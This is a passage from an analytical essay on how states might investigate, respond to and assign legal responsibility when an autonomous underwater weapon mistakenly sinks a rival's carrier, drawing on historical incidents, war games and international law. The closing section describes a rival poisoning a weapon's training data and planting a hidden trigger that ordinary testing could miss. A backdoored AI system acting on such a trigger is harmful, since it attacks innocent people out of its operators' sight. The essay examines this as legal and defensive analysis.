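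Lebow (1978), in *Accidentes y crisis*, a Spanish translation of an article for American naval officers, observes that states may take accidents for deliberate provocations and may treat some provocations as accidents. He adds that true accidents have very rarely developed into international crises. That record is only mildly reassuring for autonomous weapons, because in 1978 a government could usually question the crew that had fired, and an autonomous weapon may have no such crew.

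### Why an innocent state may keep its logs secret

A could answer many of B's questions by handing over the vehicle's logs and code, but it has good reasons to refuse even if it is innocent. B's navy could learn from the logs where the vehicle patrolled, how far away it could detect a ship and which features it used to classify one. It could then use this information to evade or fool A's other vehicles, which run the same software. The library of ship noises would also reveal which of B's submarines A had recorded. Finally, the logs might prove that A's officers had known about the fault for years, which would embarrass A and could cost it money.

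B has secrets to protect as well. To prove that the torpedo was A's, it may have to reveal how well its sonar works, and to prove that the carrier did nothing hostile, it may have to reveal how the ship manoeuvres and what it transmits. South Korea and its allies faced this problem when they wanted to convince others. Officers from Sweden, Poland and Switzerland observed UN Command's review of the Cheonan case as neutrals. They joined the interviews and saw the torpedo parts, but they could not attend the intelligence briefing. The Swedish officer received an edited version and the other two received a selection. All three endorsed the conclusion and asked for better access in future. The intelligence probably mattered most, because the link between the torpedo and a North Korean submarine depended on it.

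Judges have tolerated such secrecy. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. When the International Court of Justice asked to see the orders for the voyage, Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal.

B's government, unlike a court, has to draw some conclusion from what A does. Suppose that it starts with a 30% suspicion that the attack was deliberate. A claims that it was an accident, as 95% of innocent states and 80% of guilty ones would. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has enough cases to measure them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives B's new suspicion as

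(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.27

or about 27%. The claim hardly helps A because a guilty state would probably make it too.

B then asks for the logs. Suppose that states have claimed an accident in 1,000 sinkings, 300 of which were deliberate. Suppose also that 60% of the innocent states and 10% of the guilty ones would open their logs.

| What A does | Deliberate attacks | Accidents | Share that are deliberate |
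|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Claims an accident | 240 | 665 | 27% |
| Claims an accident and opens its logs | 24 | 399 | 6% |
| Claims an accident and refuses to open them | 216 | 266 | 45% |

If the other state opens its logs, B's suspicion falls to about 6%, even before anyone reads them. If it refuses, B's suspicion rises to about 45%, well above its starting level. But 266 of the 482 refusals come from innocent states, so a government that treated every refusal as an admission of guilt would be wrong more than half the time.

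The result depends heavily on how often innocent states open their logs. If habitual secrecy meant that only 20% of them did, a refusal would raise B's suspicion only to about 29%. If 95% did, it would raise it to about 87%. Rivals who promised each other in peacetime to open their logs, perhaps to a neutral fact-finder under a contract, would therefore learn more from a refusal. The example also assumes that a guilty state can seldom fake its logs. If half of the guilty states produced convincing forgeries, opened logs would reduce suspicion only to about 23%. Logs that A hands over on the first day are stronger evidence than those it hands over in the third month, because A has had less time to alter them.

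### Whether the rival accepts the findings

Britain and Russia both accepted the Dogger Bank report, and Russia then paid damages, although the Russian admiral on the commission had dissented. He still believed that suspicious vessels had approached the fleet with hostile intent, but he agreed with the other commissioners that the trawlers had done nothing hostile. The commissioners also declared that their findings cast no discredit on Rozhestvensky's military qualities or humanity.

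That last declaration surprised some readers in Britain. The Spectator (1905) defended it on the grounds that the admiral had believed his ships were in danger, and that the commissioners could respect this while condemning what he did. In the magazine's view, Britain had come close to war over nothing more serious than whether he had acted in good faith. The commission let Russia admit the mistake without admitting malice, and A would want the same from any inquiry into its vehicle.

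North Korea rejected the Cheonan findings the day they came out, calling them a "sheer fabrication" in a statement that Arms Control Wonk (2010) reprinted. The North offered to send its own inspectors to examine the evidence. The South replied that the matter should go through the process set up under the armistice. The North dismissed that process as defunct, and no joint inspection followed.

Outsiders also had doubts. Four Russian navy specialists examined the wreck and found several of the arguments against North Korea unconvincing, a Russian navy source said in The Hindu's *Russian probe undercuts Cheonan sinking theory*. The Korea Times (2010) described a leaked document in which the Russian team reportedly blamed a mine. In an interview republished by TokyoProgressive, Donald Gregg, a former American ambassador in Seoul, called that conclusion tentative because the Russians had not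 had access to all the material. In *Rush to Judgment* (2010), the academics Lee and Suh listed inconsistencies in the report and called for a new team to restart the investigation. The investigators responded in late July by releasing more technical detail, according to The Washington Times (2010).

The recovered parts make a strong case against North Korea, and critics of that case did not offer an equally good explanation for the parts. The case still did not produce agreement. The Security Council's statement of 9 July, reprinted in full in United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Attack on Republic of Korea Naval Ship ‘Cheonan’* (2010), condemned the attack without naming an attacker and took note of North Korea's denial.

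Membership may explain part of the difference, since Russia had an admiral on the Dogger Bank commission and North Korea had nobody on the Cheonan inquiry. Circumstances probably mattered at least as much. Russia was already fighting Japan in 1904 and could hardly fight Britain too, so it had good reason to accept a finding of honest error. North Korea was accused of murder. South Korea's president had already appeared to rule out military retaliation in April, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, so the North risked little by denying everything.

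The inquiries into Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 have lasted far longer. A missile destroyed the airliner over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014 and killed all 298 people aboard. The Dutch Safety Board, which investigated the technical cause, took 15 months to report that the weapon was a Buk, a Soviet-designed surface-to-air missile. A joint criminal inquiry by police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine took nearly four years to trace the launcher to a Russian army brigade. Its evidence included intercepted telephone calls between Russian-backed separatists, and A's vehicle would not generate such calls.

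Russia denied any involvement in shooting down Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. In 2018 it published factory records that, by its account, showed the missile had been sent to a unit in Ukraine in 1986. Even if the records were genuine, they would not show who had the missile in 2014. Secrecy also limited the evidence against Russia. The United States said it had detected the launch, but it gave Dutch prosecutors a written summary and withheld the satellite images.

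A Dutch court convicted three men of murder in their absence in 2022. The joint team suspended its work a few months later without establishing who the launcher's crew were or why they had fired. Even so, in May 2025 the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, found that Russia had broken the rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. In July the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the attack. The judges thought the crew had most likely taken the airliner for a military aircraft. They did not have to decide exactly who had fired, because they held Russia responsible for the acts of both its own soldiers and the separatists.

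Russia has appealed to the International Court of Justice against the aviation council's decision. In June 2026 it was still seeking to have the decision annulled, the Russian state news agency РИА Новости reported in *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026). By November it was also presenting the case as a way to expose bias among the investigators and the courts, another Russian agency, ПРАЙМ, reported in *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). More than twelve years after the missile hit, the governments still do not agree on who was responsible.

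## Deciding how to respond before the facts are known

B's government has to make its first decisions within hours. It cannot wait twelve years, or even the 55 days South Korea took to name the weapon that sank the Cheonan. When it makes them, it will probably know that torpedoes sank the carrier, and it may strongly suspect A, but it will not know whether anyone in A ordered the attack.

### The choices on the first night

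B can wait, demand an explanation, destroy A's other vehicles in the strait, or retaliate against A's forces more widely. It can also combine these.

B can do a lot while it waits for the facts. It can rescue the people in the water, who may number in the thousands, though the rescue ships will have to slow down or stop where a vehicle has just fired torpedoes. It can also move its other large ships out of the strait, disperse its aircraft and raise its alert. These steps make sense whether the sinking was an accident or an attack, so B has good reason to take them first. But if a war has begun, A may strike again while B is still rescuing sailors.

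A demand for an explanation is most useful if B also asks for something that an innocent government could easily do but a hostile one would resist. B could ask how many vehicles A has in the strait and where they are, and tell A to switch them off or bring them to the surface. A would lose only a patrol if the attack was a mistake, but would lose the weapons it needs if it is planning a second salvo. Another torpedo six hours later would not prove bad faith, however, because a submerged vehicle may not receive the order until it next comes up to check for messages.

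Destroying the other vehicles would protect the rescue ships and, if all went well, kill nobody. B could also easily explain it to A and to its own public. However, B's crews would have to distinguish an uncrewed vehicle from a crewed submarine by sound, and a mistake could kill everyone aboard the submarine. The vehicles also have orders to torpedo any attacker, so they might fire on B's ships for hunting them, even without a malfunction. B could also destroy the vehicle whose memory its investigators need.

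Wide retaliation makes sense only if B believes that a war has begun or is about to begin. In that case, hitting A's missile bases and ports first could save much of B's fleet, but if B is wrong, the attack would start a war. A limited strike, perhaps on the base the vehicles sail from, is less drastic, but it would probably kill people and leave A unsure whether more strikes were coming.

### Why B will want to hurry

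B has reason to fear a second attack even with proof that a software failure caused the first. The sinking has shifted the naval balance, and A's government may now see an opportunity for war even if it had no plan for one before.

If the other vehicles run the same software, the fault that sank the carrier could sink the next ship that behaves similarly. This danger is urgent, but B can avoid much of it by keeping its ships away, without attacking anyone.

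B's leaders will also face an angry public and worry that rivals will think them weak if they hold back. Deterrence is a good reason to respond. Punishment can make navies more careful about what they put to sea and discourage a government from passing off an attack as a fault, though it cannot deter an error that nobody chose. Neither effect depends on B striking within hours, so concern for deterrence is a poor reason to respond that night.

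Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Code, Command, and Conflict* that autonomous weapons are designed to cut the interval between detecting a target and firing from minutes to seconds, which leaves even less time for deliberation. B's cabinet has longer than that, but its captains may not. If they switch their own defences to automatic after the sinking, those defences could also attack the wrong target.

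### Forces that can afford to wait

The economist Schelling (1960) considered a similar problem in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, when people feared that a false alarm would start a nuclear war. "Accidents do not cause war", he wrote. "Decisions cause war." It followed that governments should work on those decisions as well as on preventing accidents.

His argument starts from the advantage of striking first. If striking an hour sooner or later makes no difference, a country's leaders can wait for better evidence. If an hour could decide the war, they are under intense pressure to act on the evidence they have. Each side knows the other is under this pressure, so one may strike first only because it expects the other to strike out of fear. Forces that can survive a surprise attack relieve the pressure on both sides, because the country that has them can take time to check an alarm and its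 rival has less reason to expect a panicked attack.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that if the sinking was an accident, striking at once costs B 100 units more than waiting a day, because B has started a needless war. If the sinking was the start of a war, waiting a day costs B W units more than striking at once. If p is the probability that a war has begun, striking at once has the lower expected cost only when

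p × W > (1 − p) × 100, or p > 100 ÷ (100 + W)

| Extra cost of waiting a day if a war has begun (W) | Probability of war above which striking at once is better |
|---|---|
| 25 | 80% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 300 | 25% |

In the earlier example, B began with a 30% suspicion that the attack was deliberate, which rose to 45% when A refused to open its logs. If we treat that suspicion as the probability that a war has begun, B should wait at either probability when its forces are secure and W is 25. If its forces are exposed and W is 300, it should strike at 30%, before hearing from A. The units are invented and no cabinet could measure them, but two governments with identical evidence could reasonably make opposite choices because one has a more vulnerable fleet.

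The loss of the carrier weakens B at once, but W depends on how much more B could lose by waiting. If B has nuclear-armed submarines hidden at sea, the sinking has not affected them, and A cannot disarm B overnight. But if B's surface fleet depends on a few large ships and its remaining carriers are in a port within range of A's missiles, B could lose most of its naval power by waiting a day. Sending those carriers to sea reduces W that same night. The loss of the carrier is also a reason for caution, since B would be starting a war without one of its most powerful ships.

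Schelling distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. Keeping some nuclear bombers in the air at all times, for example, might cause more accidents, but a country whose bombers are safely airborne has less need to attack in response to an ambiguous warning. A's vehicles, which have just sunk B's carrier, are rather like those bombers. They are scattered and hard to find, so B cannot destroy them all in one blow, and A can stay calm in a crisis.

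The argument fits the carrier less well in one respect, because Schelling was mainly concerned with alarms that might be false. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to report a computer's warning of an American missile launch because he believed, correctly, that it was an error. Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who call for a "human in the loop" imagine someone like Petrov. But while Petrov could doubt that there were any missiles, B's leaders know that the carrier has sunk and can only doubt the reason, so waiting a few minutes for another radar reading won't help them.

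A closer case occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without authorisation from Moscow. According to Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), this nearly triggered American strikes on the island's air defences. President Kennedy held back, but said that the United States should attack the missile sites if they fired on more planes. The crisis ended the next day. B could similarly hold back unless A's vehicles fire again, provided A can stop them from doing so.

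Schelling also considered how the two sides would calm down. A state that immediately tells its rival there has been an accident, and asks it to take no action until the situation is clearer, may cause less alarm than one that says nothing. Sending that message requires a working incident channel. Once both sides are on high alert, neither wants to stand down first, because the one that stays ready could then attack. He recommended working out a schedule in advance for standing down together.

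Secure forces give leaders time, but they don't remove the anger that might lead them to strike anyway. Researchers have studied that anger mainly through war games and surveys.

### What war games and surveys have found

Russia's reactions to two losses in 2015 suggest that whether an aircraft has a crew strongly affects how a state responds to losing it. In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two cases differ in other ways, so Lin-Greenberg designed war games in which only the presence of a crew varied.

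A researcher randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan an American response after a fictional state, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three that it was a crewed plane and all four people aboard had died. All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the drone teams did. If the crew had made no difference and three teams were going to choose strikes anyway, the chance that they would be the three that had lost a crew would be one in 35.

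The players' discussions help explain the result. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. They still worried about appearing weak, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force. Among the players who had lost a crew, an army colonel said "the gloves are off". Even so, these teams tried to limit the damage. One chose a single missile site, and another chose aircraft hangars where few people were likely to die. Teammates overruled an officer who wanted to move forces into position and wait.

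Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US military officers using a similar scenario. On average, they favoured milder responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. The price of the machine seems to matter much less. When Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

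The uncrewed machine was the target in these cases, but in the strait it attacks a carrier with a crew of thousands. The findings therefore suggest that A might tolerate the destruction of its vehicles, which favours that option for B. They are unfavourable to A in every other respect, since four deaths were enough for all three teams to recommend strikes. A response in kind would also be far more dangerous, because it would mean attacking another carrier, whereas a planner can answer the loss of a small plane by hitting one missile site.

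*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by RAND, an American research organisation, describes a war game in which losses of machines led to losses of people. China, the United States and Japan all had large numbers of autonomous systems. According to an account by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, China tried to blockade Japan and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent submarine-hunting aircraft, and China shot down uncrewed ones. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew after taking casualties. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

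Each attack on a machine had seemed fairly minor, but together they brought crewed vessels into the fight. B would take a similar risk if it hunted A's vehicles in waters where A's crewed submarines also operate. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve, and RAND concluded that the speed of those systems had led to inadvertent escalation. This was one exploratory game, so it shows that such a sequence is plausible but not how likely it is.

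According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND drew the broader lesson that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, and extremely likely when machines decide and people face the danger. The strait incident fits the second case, but with the roles split between two navies, since A's machine made the decision and B's sailors faced the danger.

The available evidence suggests that B would be less forgiving of a machine's mistake than of a person's. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts thought that an accident in which a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed American troops deserved retaliation more than an accident involving only human operators. They may have felt that a state accepts the risk when it hands such a decision to a machine, whereas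 human error can happen to any state. The survey also described the event as an accident. B's leaders would have to decide whether to believe that, so they could well react more harshly.

More recent research addresses parts of the question. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) reviews experiments in which people held an AI moderately responsible for harm and wanted to punish it, but mostly would not grant it the assets or independence that punishment seems to require. B's public could likewise want to punish the weapon but have only A to punish. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) tested how a drone system's autonomy affects the blame Americans place on its operators when a mistake kills civilians. People may judge a rival's forces more harshly than their own.

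B's officers may also have software that assesses the attack. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with similar members of the public in several countries, and found that the cadets' trust in algorithmic advice was better calibrated. That is mildly encouraging, though the cadets were answering a survey, without the pressure of having just lost a carrier.

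Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, built B's uncertainty into a simulated crisis between AI models. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post about the study, quotes his explanation that the simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one. Only the affected model had information that this was an accident. Its opponent was shown the action but not the intent. The design represents A's problem well, but how AI players behave is weak evidence of what a human cabinet would do.

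### When thousands die

Governments have often held back after losing dozens of people. South Korea did not retaliate militarily after 46 sailors died aboard the Cheonan, and the United States accepted Iraq's apology after 37 sailors died aboard USS Stark in 1987. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31, the United States mobilised a large force but did not strike. War games may therefore overstate the urge to retaliate. Lin-Greenberg himself warns that players may take more risks than they would in a real crisis.

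The death of most of a carrier's crew would be a loss about a hundred times larger than any of these. No peacetime accident between rivals seems to have killed nearly that many people. The United States went to war after Pearl Harbor and after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but both were deliberate, so they don't show how a country would react to an accident on that scale.

After so many deaths, B's government also couldn't keep the loss of the carrier secret or play it down, as it could with a drone, because thousands of families would want to know what happened. B's leaders would have to speak publicly before they knew much, and whatever they said about A that night would be hard to take back.

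### The Maine and the missile that landed in Pakistan

On 15 February 1898 an explosion sank the American battleship USS Maine in Havana harbour and killed about 260 men. Cuba was then a Spanish colony in revolt, and many Americans already wanted to intervene. Some newspapers blamed Spain within days. President McKinley waited for a naval court of inquiry, which concluded in March that a mine had set off the ship's magazines but could not say who was responsible. Spanish investigators blamed an explosion inside the ship. Spain proposed a joint investigation, and the United States declined.

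The United States declared war 69 days after the Maine exploded. The revolt in Cuba was the main reason, but the loss of the ship had made it much easier to win support for war. McKinley told Congress that the loss showed how intolerable conditions in Cuba had become, an argument that did not require him to prove Spain had laid a mine. In 1976 a team led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the explosion had probably started inside the ship, perhaps with a coal fire, though later investigators have disagreed.

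On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched an unarmed supersonic cruise missile that crashed about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan, killing nobody. Pakistan's military made the incident public the next day. On 11 March India's defence ministry blamed a technical malfunction, expressed regret and announced an inquiry. Pakistan complained that India had not warned it immediately and demanded a joint investigation, which it did not get. In August India dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures, which seems inconsistent with its earlier explanation. Pakistan remained dissatisfied but did not retaliate.

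The most important difference was probably the number of deaths. Pakistan pointed out that the missile had endangered airliners, and if it had hit one, India's explanation would have met a much harsher response. The launch also didn't look like an attack, because a country starting a war would be unlikely to begin with one unarmed missile. Pakistan had tracked the missile and knew where it came from, whereas in Havana nobody could be sure there had been a weapon.

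Tension was high between both pairs of countries. India and Pakistan had fought in the air in 2019, but they renewed a ceasefire in 2021, and neither government was looking for a war in March 2022. In Washington in 1898, by contrast, a strong faction wanted war with Spain. Neither India nor Spain gave any warning, though Spain could not have done so because it did not know the explosion was coming.

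India's explanation came late, but it was easier to believe than Spain's because it was an embarrassing admission. Spain could only deny involvement, as a guilty government would also have done. A is better placed than Spain in this one respect, because it has something to admit. It could tell B on the first night that the vehicle was A's and that it was trying to stop the others, before its lawyers had worked out the consequences of the admission.

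## Judging whether the state that fired broke international law

A can admit that the vehicle was its own without admitting that it broke international law. States can sink ships without owing compensation, for example in wartime. What A owes B depends on the law of state responsibility. Lawyers usually start from the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), produced by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts accept many of them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed anything.

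Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. If a court finds both attribution and breach, it considers the excuses in Articles 20 to 25. If none applies, Article 31 requires full reparation. The articles do not contain the obligations themselves, so the court has to look for those in other law, such as the UN Charter. Breach is the hard step for the carrier because the Charter does not specify what happens when a state defends itself against an attack that never took place.

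### Why the attack counts as A's act

Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ, such as a navy, counts as an act of the state. Under Article 7, this holds even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The attack therefore counts as A's act even if A's admirals had forbidden attacks on carriers.

But these articles concern what people do, and no person chose the carrier. Pacholska (2022) thinks in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that AI has created no new problem here. In her view, the officer who deploys a weapon remains responsible for using it lawfully, and that officer's conduct is the state's conduct. B would not have to prove anyone's guilt, or even a causal link between the officer's decision and the harm.

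Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, agrees that AI leaves no gap in state responsibility but thinks the role of human conduct needs more attention. She argues that attribution depends on human conduct that helped to cause the breach. When a system runs by itself, its operator may have no real influence on what it attacks, so the relevant conduct is that of the people who decided to deploy it and set its limits.

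Under both accounts, A is responsible for its vehicle's conduct because A's navy armed the vehicle, wrote its rule for identifying attackers and put it in the strait. Boutin's account is more useful to B's lawyers because it directs them to the test results and approval papers. They would not have to explain the software fault to show that A is responsible for the vehicle's conduct, because the decision to deploy it is enough of a cause.

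Some scholars have argued that a state is not responsible for a fully autonomous machine unless the state directly controls what the machine does. Pacholska responds that future weapons that can rewrite their own rules of operation should be treated legally as agents of the state. Boutin considers a similar solution but worries that it would encourage people to think of machines as having legal or moral standing. This solution is unnecessary for A's vehicle, because it applied a rule that A's officers had given it.

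If a militia had taken the vehicle, B would probably have to rely on Article 8, which covers people acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, explains that courts disagree about how much control this requires. The International Court of Justice requires effective control, meaning that the state directed or enforced the violation itself. The UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted overall control, which includes helping to organise or plan the group's operations. Zigane considers overall control better suited to AI because opaque software makes it hard to prove that a state directed a particular attack. If the militia had stolen the vehicle and took no orders from A, the attack would not be A's act under either test, but B could still complain that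 A had failed to guard its weapons.

### Which rule the sinking may have broken

In peacetime the main rule is Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which prohibits states from using force against each other. A state may still use force with the Security Council's authorisation, with the other state's consent, or in self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". B's carrier was making an ordinary passage and attacked nobody. Judged by what actually happened, A had no right to use force against it.

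If A and B had already been at war, the answer would be almost the opposite, because the law of armed conflict allows a navy to attack enemy warships. The principle of distinction, which requires fighters to tell military targets from civilian ones, does not protect a carrier. Even if the vehicle sank the carrier for a bad reason, the carrier would still be a lawful target, and A would owe nothing under that body of law. A might still be responsible for starting the war, which is a separate breach.

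A's lawyers might use this to argue that the first torpedo began an armed conflict in which the carrier was a lawful target. The argument is weak because the law on the use of force still applies during an armed conflict, and complying with the law of armed conflict does not excuse a breach of it. The International Committee of the Red Cross also considers, in its 2016 commentary on the Geneva Conventions, that a mistaken attack does not start an armed conflict if the attacking state does not endorse it.

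The case therefore depends on whether a state breaches Article 2(4) when it uses force because it honestly and reasonably, but wrongly, believes that it is under attack. Few lawyers have examined this question.

### Whether an honest mistake is a breach

Lawyers who think A broke the law can point to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs. On its wording, a mistaken belief that one has occurred is not enough. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility do not list mistake as an excuse. In 2003, in a case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice called the requirement that self-defence be necessary "strict and objective". On this reading A is in effect strictly liable, and broke the rule as soon as the torpedoes hit, however careful its engineers had been.

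The alternative is to find no breach if the state made a mistake of fact, meaning an honest and reasonable error about the circumstances. In 2020 Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, suggested that a narrow version of this approach might be appropriate for "on-the-spot defensive reactions", when the need to act is overwhelming and leaves no time to deliberate. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert group's guide to the law on cyber operations, similarly judges a claim of self-defence by what the state could reasonably conclude from the information it had at the time.

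Most of the evidence of what governments think dates from 1988, when an American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 during a fight with Iranian gunboats. The United States said it had acted in self-defence, and suggested that it might not be legally responsible if it had mistakenly believed an attack was under way. Britain, France, Italy, West Germany, Japan, Argentina and Brazil seemed to agree.

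This supports the mistake rule, but the evidence is limited. The governments were reacting to one incident during a battle, and Iran settled its case before the court could rule. The American offer to pay the families does not resolve the question either, because the payment was ex gratia, made without admitting a legal duty to pay. Pacholska points out that states compensate for obvious violations on the same basis.

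One argument for allowing mistakes is that a state that has to be certain before it defends itself may lose its fleet while it checks. It is also fair to treat a careful state differently from a reckless one. And if every error were an unlawful use of force, one of the gravest breaches a state can commit, A would have more reason to deny the attack or call it justified.

One argument against accepting a reasonable mistake as a defence is that a guilty government can claim a mistake as easily as an innocent one. Another is that B could use the same defence. Suppose A's error was reasonable, and B then reasonably but wrongly concluded that a war had begun and bombed A's bases. Neither state would have broken Article 2(4), so they could destroy much of each other's armed forces and owe each other nothing. On the strict reading, each would have to pay for the damage its own error caused.

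B's right to respond is uncertain even if it knows the sinking was an accident. In the oil platforms case, the court noted that nobody had shown that one of the mines was laid specifically to harm American ships. B could argue much more easily that it needed to destroy vehicles that might fire again than to bomb a base to punish a malfunction.

Milanovic's version also fits A's vehicle badly, because it requires someone to hold the honest belief. The captain of the American cruiser believed that a fighter was approaching. When A's vehicle fired, nobody in A believed anything about the carrier, and honesty is not a property of software. The officers wrote the rule for identifying attackers before the patrol, with plenty of time to deliberate. To use the defence, A would need a broader version that covers the decision to build and deploy the weapon.

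A wartime example from Pacholska shows how much this can matter. An automated gun guards a base at night. Villagers fleeing an attack approach it, carrying machetes for protection, and ignore the warnings, and the gun identifies them as a threat. In one variant, the commander orders the attack after sentries confirm the threat. Pacholska thinks it is defensible to find no breach of the principle of distinction if nothing more could feasibly have been done. She cites a commission that judged claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. It found no violation in Eritrean shelling of civilian property, because the evidence did not show that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. In the other variant, the gun kills the same villagers without a human order, and she finds a breach because nobody verified the target. If a court reasoned the same way about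 the use of force, A would have a weak case, since nobody verified that the carrier was attacking.

### How careful A had to be

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, tentatively concludes that a state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way when it decides to use force. For an autonomous weapon, she applies this test to the work done before deployment. A reasonable state would train the system on enough good data, test it under realistic conditions, and plan for encounters with other states' autonomous systems. It would also ensure that the system used only necessary and proportionate force, and review whether the weapon could comply with the law of armed conflict.

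Deeks would add further checks because errors here can start wars. The state should demand very high confidence in the system's performance, have friendly hackers attack it, and run it against a hostile system before deployment. She believes a reasonable state would do all this already. If governments think that is asking too much, she proposes a higher standard, "abundance of caution", modelled on rules that limit a hazard before scientists fully understand it.

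Deeks tests these standards on three invented cases, the first of which closely resembles the strait. A state's armed underwater vehicles have passed the military's standard tests, but they malfunction and mistake the peaceful passage of two rival warships through the state's territorial sea for an imminent attack, and sink both with missiles. If mistakes are no defence, the state has clearly broken the law on the use of force. If reasonable mistakes are a defence, it may not have broken any rule, provided its precautions were reasonable. Deeks thinks the state would probably fail the "abundance of caution" standard, because thorough testing should have prevented the error. She finds no breach of the law of armed conflict as long as the state had good reason to expect the vehicles to attack only military targets. Afterwards, a reasonable state would switch off the vehicles and test them again.

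Deeks seems too confident about testing. A vehicle that had passed 30,000 simulated encounters could still flag a few innocent ships a year in a busy strait, so a sinking is fairly weak evidence that the tests were careless. If judges inferred carelessness from every sinking, abundance of caution would in effect become strict liability. Otherwise, they would have to decide what error rate a state may knowingly accept, and no treaty specifies one.

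There is also reason to doubt A's defence if its navy has measured the weapon's false-alarm rate. The navy would then know before the first patrol roughly how many mistakes to expect, whereas a captain who misreads a radar screen does not know he is wrong. A would have to argue that protecting its frigates was worth that risk, which is difficult in peacetime, when there may be no attackers.

The defence is even harder to make if the state knew of the fault. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” In War*, find that the law makes states, as well as individuals, responsible for preventing certain mistakes. Operational tests of the Patriot system, for example, had shown that it misclassified aircraft, and its developers had not fully corrected this before the war in Iraq. If A's files contained similar test results, its lawyers could hardly call the error reasonable.

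Weapons reviews are meant to catch such problems. Under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Boutin argues that a state can therefore be responsible before a weapon has hurt anyone, if it goes ahead with a system it knows cannot comply. But reviewers have no agreed standard for how reliable a weapon must be. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, noted in a report that a weapon might recognise lawful targets 30%, 80% or 100% of the time in tests, and that reviewers could only judge case by case what was acceptable.

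Even a perfect test score might not help B, because reviewers concentrate on the law of armed conflict, under which a carrier is a lawful target. A's vehicle could recognise every warship correctly and pass its review, yet still be unable to tell an attack from an aircraft launch. A would need to test the vehicle separately for peacetime use.

Deeks would make A prove that its error was honest and reasonable. This seems right, because A holds the test results, the training data and the logs. The Oil Platforms case offers some precedent, since the court required the United States, which was pleading self-defence, to prove that Iran had attacked it. The court was more cautious in the Corfu Channel case, where it left the burden of proof on Britain but let it rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the waters where the mines had been. A careful state might lose its case under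 Deeks's rule by keeping its logs secret, but the alternative is probably worse, since B would have to prove carelessness from records it may never see.

### When a rival tampers, or two machines meet

In Deeks's second case, a rival poisons the data on which a state trains its underwater vehicles, knowing that the vehicles may then fire at harmless objects. They misidentify a neighbouring country's cruise ship, carrying 1,000 passengers, as a warship about to attack. They launch missiles at the ship and at a naval operations centre in the neighbour's territory.

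Her verdict on the state that owns the vehicles depends on when the rival interfered. If the rival interfered before the weapons review, the owner is probably responsible, assuming a reasonable state would have had security to keep the rival out and tests to reveal the damage. If the rival hacked the finished vehicles despite reasonable security, the owner might have met the standard of care, or it might have an excuse. Under abundance of caution, the owner would probably still be responsible unless its cybersecurity was extremely good and nobody could have foreseen that a rival had the skill to break in.

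The assumption about tests is again optimistic, because an intruder could plant an error that appears only when a large ship speeds up near a frigate, a combination that ordinary tests might never include. A court would then have to decide whether failing to find a well-hidden fault was unreasonable.

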